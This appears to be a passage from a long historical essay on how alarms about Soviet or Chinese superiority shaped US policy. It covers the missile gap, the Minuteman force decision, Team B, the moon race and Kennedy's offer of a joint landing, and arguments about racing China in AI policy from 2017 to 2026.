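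Critics accused the administration of dishonesty when it lowered its forecast, because it seemed to have redefined the problem to make it disappear in an election year. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had said in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, explaining that intelligence agencies now judged what Soviet leaders intended to do and not just what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson then summoned Dulles to a hearing to explain why the government had changed its "yardstick".

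John F. Kennedy warned the Senate about the missile gap in August 1958 and made American weakness a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Military Wiki, Dulles told him and Johnson about the conflicting estimates in July 1960. Kennedy may therefore have known that the claim was doubtful. But according to the CIA's 1968 review, the official forecast had hardly changed by election day and still gave the Soviet Union 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. The United States had 42 ICBMs at that point, according to McNamara. If Kennedy trusted the official forecast, he could honestly have expected a Soviet lead in ICBMs.

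Even on those figures, the Soviet Union would not have led in nuclear weapons as a whole. In mid-1961 the United States also had 80 Polaris missiles on submarines and about 1,700 bombers. The term "missile gap" was misleading partly because it presented a comparison of one weapon as a judgement about national strength.

The controversy also indirectly harmed diplomacy. Eisenhower had suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control. Demands for better evidence about Soviet missiles persuaded him to resume them. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. Two weeks later, the incident caused the collapse of a Paris summit where Eisenhower had hoped to make progress on a nuclear test ban. Parkinson and Potter write that the missile gap controversy "led directly" to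 the lost flight. Khrushchev still had a choice about how to respond, but the gap claim helped to prevent cooperation even though no one had argued against cooperating.

### Four launchers

Satellites finally settled whether there was a missile gap. In August 1960 the first successful flight of Corona, a secret American spy satellite, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The early pictures were blurred and covered only part of the country. To disprove the gap, analysts had to show that there were no missiles in any of the places where they might be, which took another year.

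McNamara doubted the missile gap almost as soon as he took office. In January 1961 he and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in it, looked through the Corona photographs themselves and found no Soviet launchers. In February, McNamara told reporters there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. Newspapers reported that the gap did not exist, and the White House, embarrassed so soon after the election, said it had not yet reached a conclusion.

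During the spring and summer, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. Better photographs also showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. In September, the intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) reproduces that estimate, including the Air Force's dissent, which put the number at about 50.

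The Soviet Union had actually deployed four ICBMs. Its first ICBM was powerful and reliable, but it needed enormous launch facilities and a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. American analysts had seen that the missile worked and wrongly inferred that the Soviet Union would build hundreds.

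The same September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Western Europe. America's allies faced a serious threat, but the public argument was about intercontinental missiles.

### A thousand Minuteman missiles

In the same month, McNamara recommended that the United States plan for 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967. The Minuteman was a new ICBM that could launch within minutes from an underground silo. His plan put 900 in silos and 100 on trains, while the Air Force wanted 2,600. Including older ICBMs and Polaris missiles, McNamara's total was 1,887, compared with 3,569 under the Air Force and Navy proposals.

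McNamara argued that the larger force would cost about $10 billion more over five years and achieve little extra. His staff calculated what each force could destroy in 1967 after a surprise Soviet attack. In the middle of three scenarios, both forces would destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. The larger force would do better against military targets, but McNamara did not think this was worth the money.

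McNamara also rejected "minimum deterrence", under which the United States would keep a much smaller force, with only enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities after being attacked. He argued that war might start by accident or in spite of deterrence, in which case striking Soviet bases and missile sites could limit the damage to America. He also argued that if the United States could only destroy cities, the Soviet Union might doubt that America would use nuclear weapons to defend its allies. At the other extreme, he opposed seeking the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because the attempt would probably fail and might provoke an arms race.

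These arguments depended on missiles that the Soviet Union had not yet built, though not on a missile gap. McNamara's target list for 1967 had between 1,350 and 2,200 entries, of which 400 to 1,100 were missile sites hardened against attack. He admitted that there was no evidence of such hardening yet. His calculations suggested that 1,000 Minuteman missiles would not limit the damage much. In the middle scenario, American forces would destroy only 7 percent of the hardened sites.

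McNamara's forecast was also out of date. He expected 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964, the same range as in the June estimate, and noted that the United States would match even the Air Force's forecast of 850. By the time the September estimate appeared, the Air Force had cut its forecast for mid-1963 from 550 launchers to 250. But McNamara was right that the Soviet Union would eventually build many hardened silos, and he could not wait and see because a new Minuteman took about two years to order and install.

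Most of the White House advisers who had reviewed the plan believed that it went beyond what could be justified "on purely military grounds", according to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961). The memorandum refers to General Maxwell Taylor in the third person, so another adviser probably drafted it. The advisers pointed out that McNamara's case against the Air Force also counted against his own figure, especially given the new intelligence. They asked why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities when the 29 it had already committed to could threaten about 150. They also wondered whether a large American force would lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles than it otherwise would.

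The memorandum does not propose a specific number of Minuteman missiles. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that White House staff thought 450 would be as effective as the 950 then under discussion. In his account, McNamara agreed but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". This second-hand story conflicts with the strategic reasons McNamara gave in writing, though he may have believed those reasons and also thought a lower number would be hard to defend in public.

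The November memorandum supports the political explanation. It warned that accepting McNamara's plan, or a smaller one, might require a major effort to change "a fairly widespread national attitude" that security depended on ever more missiles and airpower. The administration would have to tell the public, for the first time, that the country was approaching the number it needed. Kennedy had spent two years telling voters the opposite. The memorandum is some of the best evidence that gap claims narrowed the options, because it was written at the time by presidential advisers who favoured a smaller force. But it doesn't attribute the public attitude to the missile gap in particular, and Americans had worried about Soviet bombs and bombers since 1949.

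There had also been early support for a smaller force. Six days after Kennedy's inauguration, Pentagon analysts briefed McNamara on a study of strategic weapons. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the study found that the United States should be able to retaliate strongly even against "threats larger by far than any indicated by intelligence estimates", and that attacking Soviet weapons was not a dependable way to prevent unacceptable damage at home. Officials had these arguments from the start but chose to build a larger force.

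The planned number of missiles stayed near 1,000 after further bargaining. By late 1963 the government had approved 950 and the Pentagon was asking for 1,200. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, budget director Kermit Gordon advised that 950 would be virtually enough to guarantee the destruction of the Soviet Union as a society, even on pessimistic assumptions. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, Smith, a member of the White House staff, doubted the Pentagon's method because planners who justified each extra missile by showing that its benefit exceeded its cost could go on building well past the point of diminishing returns. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a later Pentagon memorandum, kept the force at 1,000, the number the United States deployed.

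By November 1961 the government had ordered 600 Minuteman missiles, largely under budgets it drew up before the September estimate. Fear of a Soviet lead may have influenced those orders, but it can't directly explain the 400 added later, because by then officials knew that the United States was well ahead. If the missile gap claim affected the later decision, it did so through voters, Congress and the Air Force, whose expectations did not fall as quickly as the estimates.

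### Team B and the window of vulnerability

Over the next decade the Soviet Union built the missile force that Americans had imagined in 1957. A later estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964. By 1972, when the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 built or under construction, compared with 1,054 in the United States. In 1974 Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had underestimated this growth year after year. After the missile gap, critics suspected that analysts had become complacent.

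In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush allowed groups of outsiders to examine the agency's secret evidence and write competing estimates. The best-known group, Team B, studied Soviet objectives under Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It argued that CIA analysts had missed this because they counted weapons and assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

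The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* traces the A-B team exercise to growing concern about ten years of Soviet expansion and disagreement about what that expansion meant. The committee thought outside review was legitimate and some of the criticisms were valid. But it found that the organisers had chosen people from only one part of the range of expert opinion. Everyone on the outside team already took a dark view of Soviet intentions, so their agreement was weak evidence that the view was right.

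People still disagree about whether Team B's criticisms were right. The CIA's contemporary comment, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepted that the agency had made too little effort to understand the motives behind Soviet policy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still distort American assessments of rivals. But the historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Team B*, concluded after reading the declassified records that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms were wrong.

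Team B's predictions about Soviet weapons were inaccurate. It described the Soviet economy as large and growing, and expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as there were. It also repeated a mistake from the missile gap. When it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines, it suggested that such a system might already be in service. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976, the year Team B wrote its report. Team B's broader claim about Soviet intentions is harder to test, because a government can plan to win a nuclear war without wanting to start one.

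The "window of vulnerability" made these worries more specific. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was expected to have 308 large missiles with ten accurate warheads each, for a total of 3,080. It could aim two at every American ICBM silo and still have almost a thousand left. After such a strike, an American president would have only bombers and submarine missiles, which were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. If he attacked Soviet cities instead, the remaining Soviet missiles would destroy American cities. The argument was that he might therefore give in, and that a Soviet leader who foresaw this might be bolder in a crisis.

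The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and academics, spread the argument. The committee began its public work in November 1976, days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency. One of its founders, Paul Nitze, had helped write the Gaither report and had served on Team B. The committee campaigned against SALT II, a treaty Carter signed in 1979 to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Dozens of its members later joined Ronald Reagan's administration.

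American policy moved in the direction the committee wanted. Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but in 1979 he approved the MX, a new ICBM with ten warheads. He planned to move 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters so Soviet planners would not know where to aim. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, he asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II and proposed larger increases in military spending. Reagan revived the B-1, and between 1980 and 1985 the Pentagon's budget grew by about half after inflation.

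SALT II is the clearest example of an agreement lost in this period, but the window of vulnerability was only one reason. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have made ratification difficult in any case. Both governments broadly observed the treaty's limits until 1986 without ratifying it, so the failure to ratify did less practical than political damage.

Reagan's decision about where to put the MX missile suggests that the window of vulnerability was not the main reason for building it. He had campaigned on the danger to American silos, but in 1981 he dropped Carter's plan to move the missiles among shelters, which was unpopular in Nevada and Utah. In April 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, recommended putting 100 MX missiles into the existing Minuteman silos that were supposed to be vulnerable. Congress eventually paid for 50.

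The Scowcroft Commission accepted that Soviet missiles could threaten the silos, but it did not accept that this left the country open to attack. Bombers, submarines and ICBMs protected one another. If Soviet submarines fired at American bomber bases from close range, their missiles would arrive well before the ICBMs from Soviet territory, and the president would have time to launch the Minuteman force. If the Soviet Union timed all its missiles to arrive together, the bombers would have enough warning to take off. Submarines at sea would survive in either case. This had also been true during the 1980 campaign. The commission still wanted the MX, partly to show national resolve and put pressure on the Soviet Union in negotiations.

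### The dispute over causes

Historians and former officials disagree about how much the gap claims mattered. In its 1968 review, the CIA maintained that intelligence estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but "did not cause it". It blamed the sudden progress of Soviet rockets and public comparisons of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. Kaplan gives more weight to the Air Force's interests and to assumptions about Soviet aims. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the Australian scholar Desmond Ball argued that the size of the American missile force came from bargaining between the White House, the Pentagon, the services and Congress, and that no strategic calculation required 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

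Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that the United States had mostly underestimated Soviet missile deployments after 1961. If so, exaggerated fear can't be the general explanation for its nuclear programmes. He also observed that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen for much of that time, which is not what a spiralling arms race would produce. This is a good argument against the simple theory that every alarm leads to a build-up, but it doesn't explain the years from 1957 to 1961, when the United States overestimated Soviet deployments and its own programmes grew quickly.

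Eisenhower and Kennedy received much the same official forecasts in 1960, but Eisenhower resisted a larger build-up and Kennedy campaigned for one, so an alarming estimate was not enough to determine policy. Eisenhower had more experience in judging military claims and had access to the evidence on the bomber gap. He was also defending his own record, while Kennedy was attacking it. By late 1961 Kennedy knew there was no missile gap and still approved a large force, so a build-up did not require belief in a gap.

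Gap claims seem to have had the most influence when they added a deadline to an existing campaign. The Air Force wanted bombers in 1948, ICBMs in 1957 and a new missile in the 1970s, and each time a forecast of Soviet superiority within a few years made it harder for a president to delay. Without the claims, the United States would almost certainly still have built B-52s, Minuteman missiles and some replacement for them, because the rivalry was real. It might have built fewer, or built them more slowly, but nobody can say precisely how many fewer.

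American decisions may also have influenced the Soviet build-up that later caused alarm. Kennedy's advisers raised this possibility in November 1961, and the security dilemma would predict it. But the September estimate shows that Soviet designers had been working on better ICBMs since about 1958, and it judged that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred. A smaller Minuteman force might have reduced the eventual Soviet total, but it would probably not have prevented a build-up.

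### Agreements made during the alarm

The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union even while it feared Soviet superiority. In the autumn of 1958, when official forecasts of Soviet missiles were close to their peak, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests and suspended their own tests in the meantime. The pause lasted almost three years, until Khrushchev ended it in September 1961. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

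The treaty had a modest effect on the arms competition. It allowed underground tests, and the American military chiefs supported it on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of them. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Cooperation and competition continued together, and Kennedy signed the treaty while the Air Force was still installing Minuteman missiles.

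The treaty is also limited evidence that rivals can cooperate despite claims of a gap. By 1963 American leaders knew they were ahead, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. A government that believed it was losing would have found it harder to accept limits on testing. The 1958 testing pause is stronger evidence because it came at the height of the alarm, but Eisenhower, who agreed to it, had never fully believed in the gap.

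## The moon race and Kennedy's offer of a joint landing

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. Eight days later, in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), President Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union with an orbiting laboratory, a trip around the moon or a landing on it, or whether something else promised "dramatic results in which we could win". In September 1963 he proposed sharing the project, asking the United Nations why the first flight to the moon should be a national competition. His proposal was a test of whether a leader who has framed something as a race can later turn it into a joint effort.

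### Choosing a race America could win

Kennedy tried cooperation first. As a candidate he had warned of a missile gap and said the country was losing a "strategic space race", but in January 1961 he offered to work with the Soviet Union on weather prediction, communications satellites and planetary exploration. According to Watanabe's *The Kennedy Administration and Project Apollo* (2009), Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recommended programmes that would not stimulate competition. In March the White House declined to start Apollo, NASA's plan for more advanced human flights. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Kennedy also hesitated in April when he heard that a moon landing would cost more than $20 billion.

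Gagarin's flight and, days later, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs changed Kennedy's mind. No document explicitly ties the invasion to the space decision, but his aide McGeorge Bundy later thought that if the invasion had succeeded, the president might have "dawdled a little longer".

Kennedy's advisers favoured the moon because it was far enough away to give the United States time to catch up. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, saw "no chance" of being first with a laboratory for several people but some chance of being first to fly around the moon. Johnson suggested in his reply to Kennedy, reproduced by The Black Vault, that America could conceivably land first by 1966 or 1967. On 8 May, NASA's head, James Webb, and Defense Secretary McNamara recommended projects "aimed at enhancing national prestige" and described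 lunar exploration as part of the Cold War battle. They did not rely mainly on its military or scientific value. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade. *Chariots for Apollo* notes that Americans had by then spent 15 minutes and 22 seconds in human spaceflight.

Congress agreed with almost no opposition. It authorised $1.78 billion for NASA in fiscal year 1962, according to the JFK Library. For 1963 the House approved $3.67 billion, more than twice as much, by 343 votes to 0, according to *Progress in Washington*.

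These votes show that Apollo was popular, but members of Congress could have supported it for reasons other than rivalry, such as jobs or scientific interest. Events in the summer of 1963 are better evidence that the money depended on having a rival. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell returned from a tour of Soviet observatories and reported that the Soviet Union had apparently postponed a human landing. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told him that scientists could not yet protect cosmonauts from solar outbursts or bring them home safely at a reasonable cost, and that robots could explore the moon more cheaply. NASA's *The Partnership*, the official history of the later joint mission, links the rumour of a Soviet withdrawal to substantial cuts in NASA's budget. The administration failed to recover about $600 million, roughly a tenth of what it had requested.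 Critics were also attacking Apollo's cost, so the rumour probably doesn't explain the whole cut.

When reporters asked in July whether America would continue if the Soviet Union dropped out, Kennedy said it should. A landing would demonstrate "the capacity to dominate space", which he considered essential for a leading power. This argument let him defend Apollo even without a Soviet competitor, but it made sharing the landing harder to justify.

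### From Vienna to the United Nations

Kennedy sought a joint programme while preparing to announce the race. In the days before his May 1961 speech committing the United States to a moon landing, his brother Robert and Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised space cooperation with Soviet officials, without success. On 3 June, nine days after the speech, Kennedy proposed a joint lunar programme to Khrushchev at their summit in Vienna. Khrushchev accepted, then declined the next day because the two countries had not agreed on disarmament. Khrushchev had set the same condition in February, three months before the speech.

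Talk of cooperation resumed after John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in February 1962. Khrushchev congratulated Kennedy and suggested that the two countries pool their efforts. In his reply, summarised in the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021), Kennedy proposed a joint weather satellite system, shared tracking services and exchanges of medical data, and raised the possibility of jointly exploring the moon with unmanned craft. In June negotiators reached a narrower agreement on weather satellites, communications satellites and research on the Earth's magnetic field. They kept working on the details during the Cuban missile crisis that October. The agreement coordinated the two countries' separate programmes and did not affect the race to land people on the moon.

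By September 1963, after the two governments had signed the test ban treaty, a bigger offer seemed possible. Two days before Kennedy's address to the United Nations, Bundy told him he had to choose between pressing for cooperation and using the Soviet effort "as a spur to our own". If the United States competed, Bundy wrote, it should try hard to land by 1970. "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off," he added, and the White House could say that its crash effort had made the Soviet Union ready to cooperate. Bundy evidently thought a president could end the race once it had served its purpose.

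Kennedy made the offer with little preparation. He asked Webb whether he had enough control of NASA to stop its staff from undercutting him, and Webb said he did. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger then drafted a paragraph that was not in the versions of the speech NASA had seen. Nobody held consultations on the joint expedition like those of 1961, when Johnson spent weeks consulting agencies, space specialists and members of Congress before Kennedy announced the goal of a moon landing.

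On 20 September Kennedy told the General Assembly that there was room for new cooperation in space, including "a joint expedition to the moon". He asked why the two countries should duplicate so much research, construction and expense, and proposed sending representatives of all countries instead of one.

### The response in Moscow and Washington

Soviet diplomats in the hall were pleased. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good", according to the UPI news report *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963). But the Soviet government made no official comment, and the Soviet press mostly ignored the proposal. One Moscow paper dismissed it as a propaganda stunt. That summer, Dryden had similarly taken Keldysh's remarks for a ploy to make the Americans submit their lunar plans to foreign scrutiny.

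Khrushchev's statements were hard to interpret. On 26 October he said his country was not at present planning to send cosmonauts to the moon, but within two weeks he was denying that it had given up. The Soviet Union did not begin its human landing programme until August 1964. The two countries were competing in space, but for more than three years the United States had been racing towards a moon landing that its rival had not yet committed to attempting.

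Kennedy's offer unsettled Apollo's supporters in Washington. Albert Thomas and Olin Teague, Democratic congressmen from Texas, where NASA had its centre for human spaceflight, sent him letters of protest. Three days after the speech, Kennedy assured Thomas that cooperation did not justify "slackening or weakness in our space effort" and was another reason to press ahead. He was trying to keep the support he had gained from the race while offering to share the moon landing with the Soviet Union.

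The House was not reassured, and on 10 October it voted 125 to 110 to forbid a joint landing with any communist country, according to Real Time 1960s' *President Kennedy presides at NASA ceremony*. The same bill provided $5.1 billion for the space programme, the Chicago Tribune (1963) reported. The final law was broader. It prohibited NASA from using its appropriation for a manned lunar landing "carried out jointly by the United States and any other country" without the consent of Congress. Congress repeated the restriction in NASA's appropriations through fiscal year 1966.

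Thomas Pelly, a Republican congressman, led the effort to add the restriction. Watanabe associates the restriction with opponents of Apollo, who saw Kennedy's speech as a chance to stop the programme. NASA's history treats it as the clearest expression of a national determination to land first. The second reading fits the votes better, because members who wanted to end Apollo had little reason to give it $5.1 billion. Some members may have objected to working with communists. The House version would have allowed a joint landing with Britain, which suggests that members cared about who the partner was as well as the glory of landing alone.

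Johnson, who had become president after Kennedy's assassination on 22 November, signed the law but objected to the restriction. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, Johnson (1963) said it would have no practical effect because there was no chance of a joint landing that fiscal year. But he objected that it reduced his flexibility and might make other countries doubt that America was willing to cooperate.

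### Why there was no joint landing

Watanabe thinks that if Kennedy had lived, Khrushchev might have accepted his offer and the two countries might have landed together in some form. Kennedy had not abandoned the idea. On 29 October Wiesner suggested that the Soviet Union provide unmanned exploration and logistic support for an American landing, and on 12 November Kennedy ordered NASA to prepare a specific plan. Wiesner's proposal was much smaller than Kennedy's offer at the United Nations. The Soviet Union would have been helping its rival to win, and Wiesner recommended the proposal partly because it would leave Apollo "intact".

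Kennedy's death is also a weak explanation, because Johnson had his ambassador renew the offer at the United Nations on 2 December. The ambassador added that the countries could take shorter steps if giant ones were impossible. The House had voted for the restriction while Kennedy was alive. Johnson may have cared less about the idea, but the Soviets had not accepted the offer, so he had nothing to act on.

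Secrecy was a more serious obstacle. In January 1964 NASA reported to Johnson that the Soviet Academy had missed most of its deadlines under the existing agreement. The previous June, Soviet scientists had exchanged results from a Mars flight for American results from Venus but refused to explain their instruments well enough for anyone to interpret the data. NASA did not know what the Soviet lunar plans were and was not certain that there were any. It therefore proposed that the two sides first exchange past results that it could check against other sources, then general descriptions of their lunar programmes, and only later take up joint projects.

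The same report shows how competition made even modest exchanges difficult. Both countries needed to know what the moon's surface was like to finish designing a lander. If one was far ahead, it would already have this information and little reason to trade. If they were close, a surprising discovery about the surface might decide who landed first, so the country that made it might want to keep it secret. NASA also advised against any project that would make the United States dependent on Soviet performance, which ruled out a landing in which either country needed the other's spacecraft. These obstacles came from the contest itself and would have existed even if politicians had never used the word "race".

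The space programs' military ties increased secrecy. NASA warned Johnson that space technology was partly interchangeable with military technology. According to NASA's *The Partnership*, Khrushchev said in a 1962 interview that a joint moon expedition was technically possible and that the military character of rockets was the only obstacle. At the time of the Vienna summit, he may also have feared that American engineers working with his rocket builders would discover how few missiles he had.

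Khrushchev was already demanding disarmament before the moon race began, so the race frame can't explain why he refused in 1961. Its influence is easier to see in Washington, where Kennedy and his advisers had promoted Apollo as a way to beat the Soviet Union, and the programme's supporters resisted when he proposed to share it. Soviet reluctance was probably enough on its own to prevent a joint landing. But if Khrushchev had accepted, Kennedy would have had to win over a Congress he had helped persuade that the United States needed to get there first.

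Kennedy repeatedly proposed a joint landing, officials studied it, and members of Congress voted on it. The option therefore stayed in debate, unlike negotiation before the Gulf War in Entman's example. The race frame seems to have made cooperation politically difficult but not unthinkable.

### Cooperation during and after the race

In his 1963 speech, Kennedy also accepted a Soviet suggestion to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in spacecraft, and the United Nations endorsed such a ban the following month. It became part of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which also prohibits countries from claiming the moon or building military bases there. The two governments were able to conclude the treaty while still competing to land because it restricted weapons without requiring either country to slow its lunar programme, reveal its rockets or share the credit.

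The United States and the Soviet Union flew a joint human mission only after the United States had won the moon race. Apollo astronauts landed on the moon six times between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet Academy agreed in 1970 to discuss a joint mission, according to Astronomy's *50 years since the 'Handshake in Space'*. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed an agreement to develop a shared docking system, and an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked in orbit on 17 July 1975. During the preparations, Nixon had told a Soviet scientist, "It doesn't matter who is first because we will share the results," which would have been hard for an American president to say about the moon in 1963.

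RussianSpaceWeb's *Origin of the Apollo-Soyuz project* concludes that competition had ruled out a joint mission until the moon race effectively ended in 1969. The timing supports this, but relations between the two countries were also improving, and they were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. Apollo-Soyuz was easier to arrange than a joint landing because each country could launch its own crew on its own rocket. In 1963 Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's human spaceflight centre, had said he trembled "at the thought of the integration problems" in combining two countries' equipment. Apollo-Soyuz reduced those problems mainly to a docking system and shared flight procedures.

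Better relations may have been needed to start this cooperation, but some of it continued when relations worsened. The National Security Archive notes that the two countries kept working together in space after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after Soviet negotiators walked out of arms control talks in the 1980s.

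## The China argument in American AI rule-making, 2017–2026

Since 2017, Americans have cited competition with China as a reason to spend more on military AI, to stop selling China advanced chips, to sell more American technology abroad, to block state safety laws and, in 2026, to pass a federal safety law. The argument is easy to find in speeches and official documents, but it is harder to tell whether it changed a decision. The order of events is often the best evidence, because an argument that first appears after a decision can't have caused it.

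### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

American companies began citing China's ambitions soon after the State Council published its 2017 plan. Transformer describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote of a contest at least as important as the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI instead raised billions from private investors.

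In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that if America restricted uses such as facial recognition, its companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors". He was testifying because a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but it had not passed one before either, so the warning may have made no difference.

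The National Security Commission on AI had more influence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired this government panel, and many of its members came from the technology industry. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended more research funding, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. WIRED traced the policy to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. The Pentagon followed the commission's spending advice less closely, and its budget requests for AI slightly more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

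The chip export controls clearly resulted from concern about China, because they would have had no purpose without a rival. But they are evidence of the effects of rivalry and of beliefs about Chinese progress, not of the effect of the word "race". An official who never thought of AI as a race could have supported them to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior officials increasingly worried that China might reach AGI first. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's team had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". His administration saw AI as a race but still introduced safety rules. In October 2023, Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

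### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected superintelligence to give whoever built it a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thought China could still build it first. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply.

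Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", crediting the idea to a RAND draft. Allied countries would build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the necessary chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming democracies. Countries that refused would face a coalition with a superior, AI-enhanced military. His argument depends on who leads as well as on speed, because he thinks a lasting Chinese lead would be far more dangerous than a democratic one.

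David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a commercial case. He wanted other countries to build on American chips, models and standards, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Someone can hold this view without expecting AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for racing before arguing against it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it could dominate everyone else, that a country's safety depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or will. Supporters add that early AGI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner. They also argue that slowing AI development would slow safety research, because researchers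 need powerful models to study and to help with their work.

On these assumptions, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the philosophers' illustration, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

### Replies to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four assumptions and argue that racing is still a mistake, even for the likely winner. A country that rushes is more likely to lose control of its AI, and a rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack before the race is over. If these dangers lower the value of racing alone below 3 points, the game becomes a stag hunt. They then question whether AGI would really give one country the power to dominate the rest, and recommend cooperation, perhaps with deterrence, to make the rival less likely to race.

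They concede that racing might be justified if the rival were certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. A country may not need to be certain, though. In the earlier example of two developers facing a 20 percent chance of disaster, hurrying was the better choice even if there was only a one in four chance that the other would hurry. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether each country can check what the other is doing.

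Their argument also doesn't apply to Sacks, because they count something as a race only if it ends in a decisive advantage ("there is no GDP race"). Abiri's argument applies to both kinds of race, because he disputes the claim that safety rules make a country lose its lead. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for an advantage that lasts months. If every country gives up its rules to get ahead, they all lose their safeguards and none gains a lasting lead, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

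Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that a lead of months would be enough if AI were about to start improving itself. A shrinking gap could equally be a reason to hurry. Abiri is more persuasive when he argues that rules need not slow a country down much. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, and one review of it found that effects on competitiveness were generally small. That finding supports this argument, but not his stronger claim that rules often speed up innovation. The delay also depends on the rule, since publishing a safety plan takes less time than waiting for a licence.

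Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, ask why a supposed AI race should justify looser safety standards than a real nuclear one did. American engineers developed modern risk analysis for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union. One of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people at most. But Starr's limit was for power stations, while the race was to build weapons, for which governments accepted much greater dangers. The example shows that a country can keep strict civilian standards during an arms race, but it is weaker evidence that a country can do so for the technology it is racing to build.

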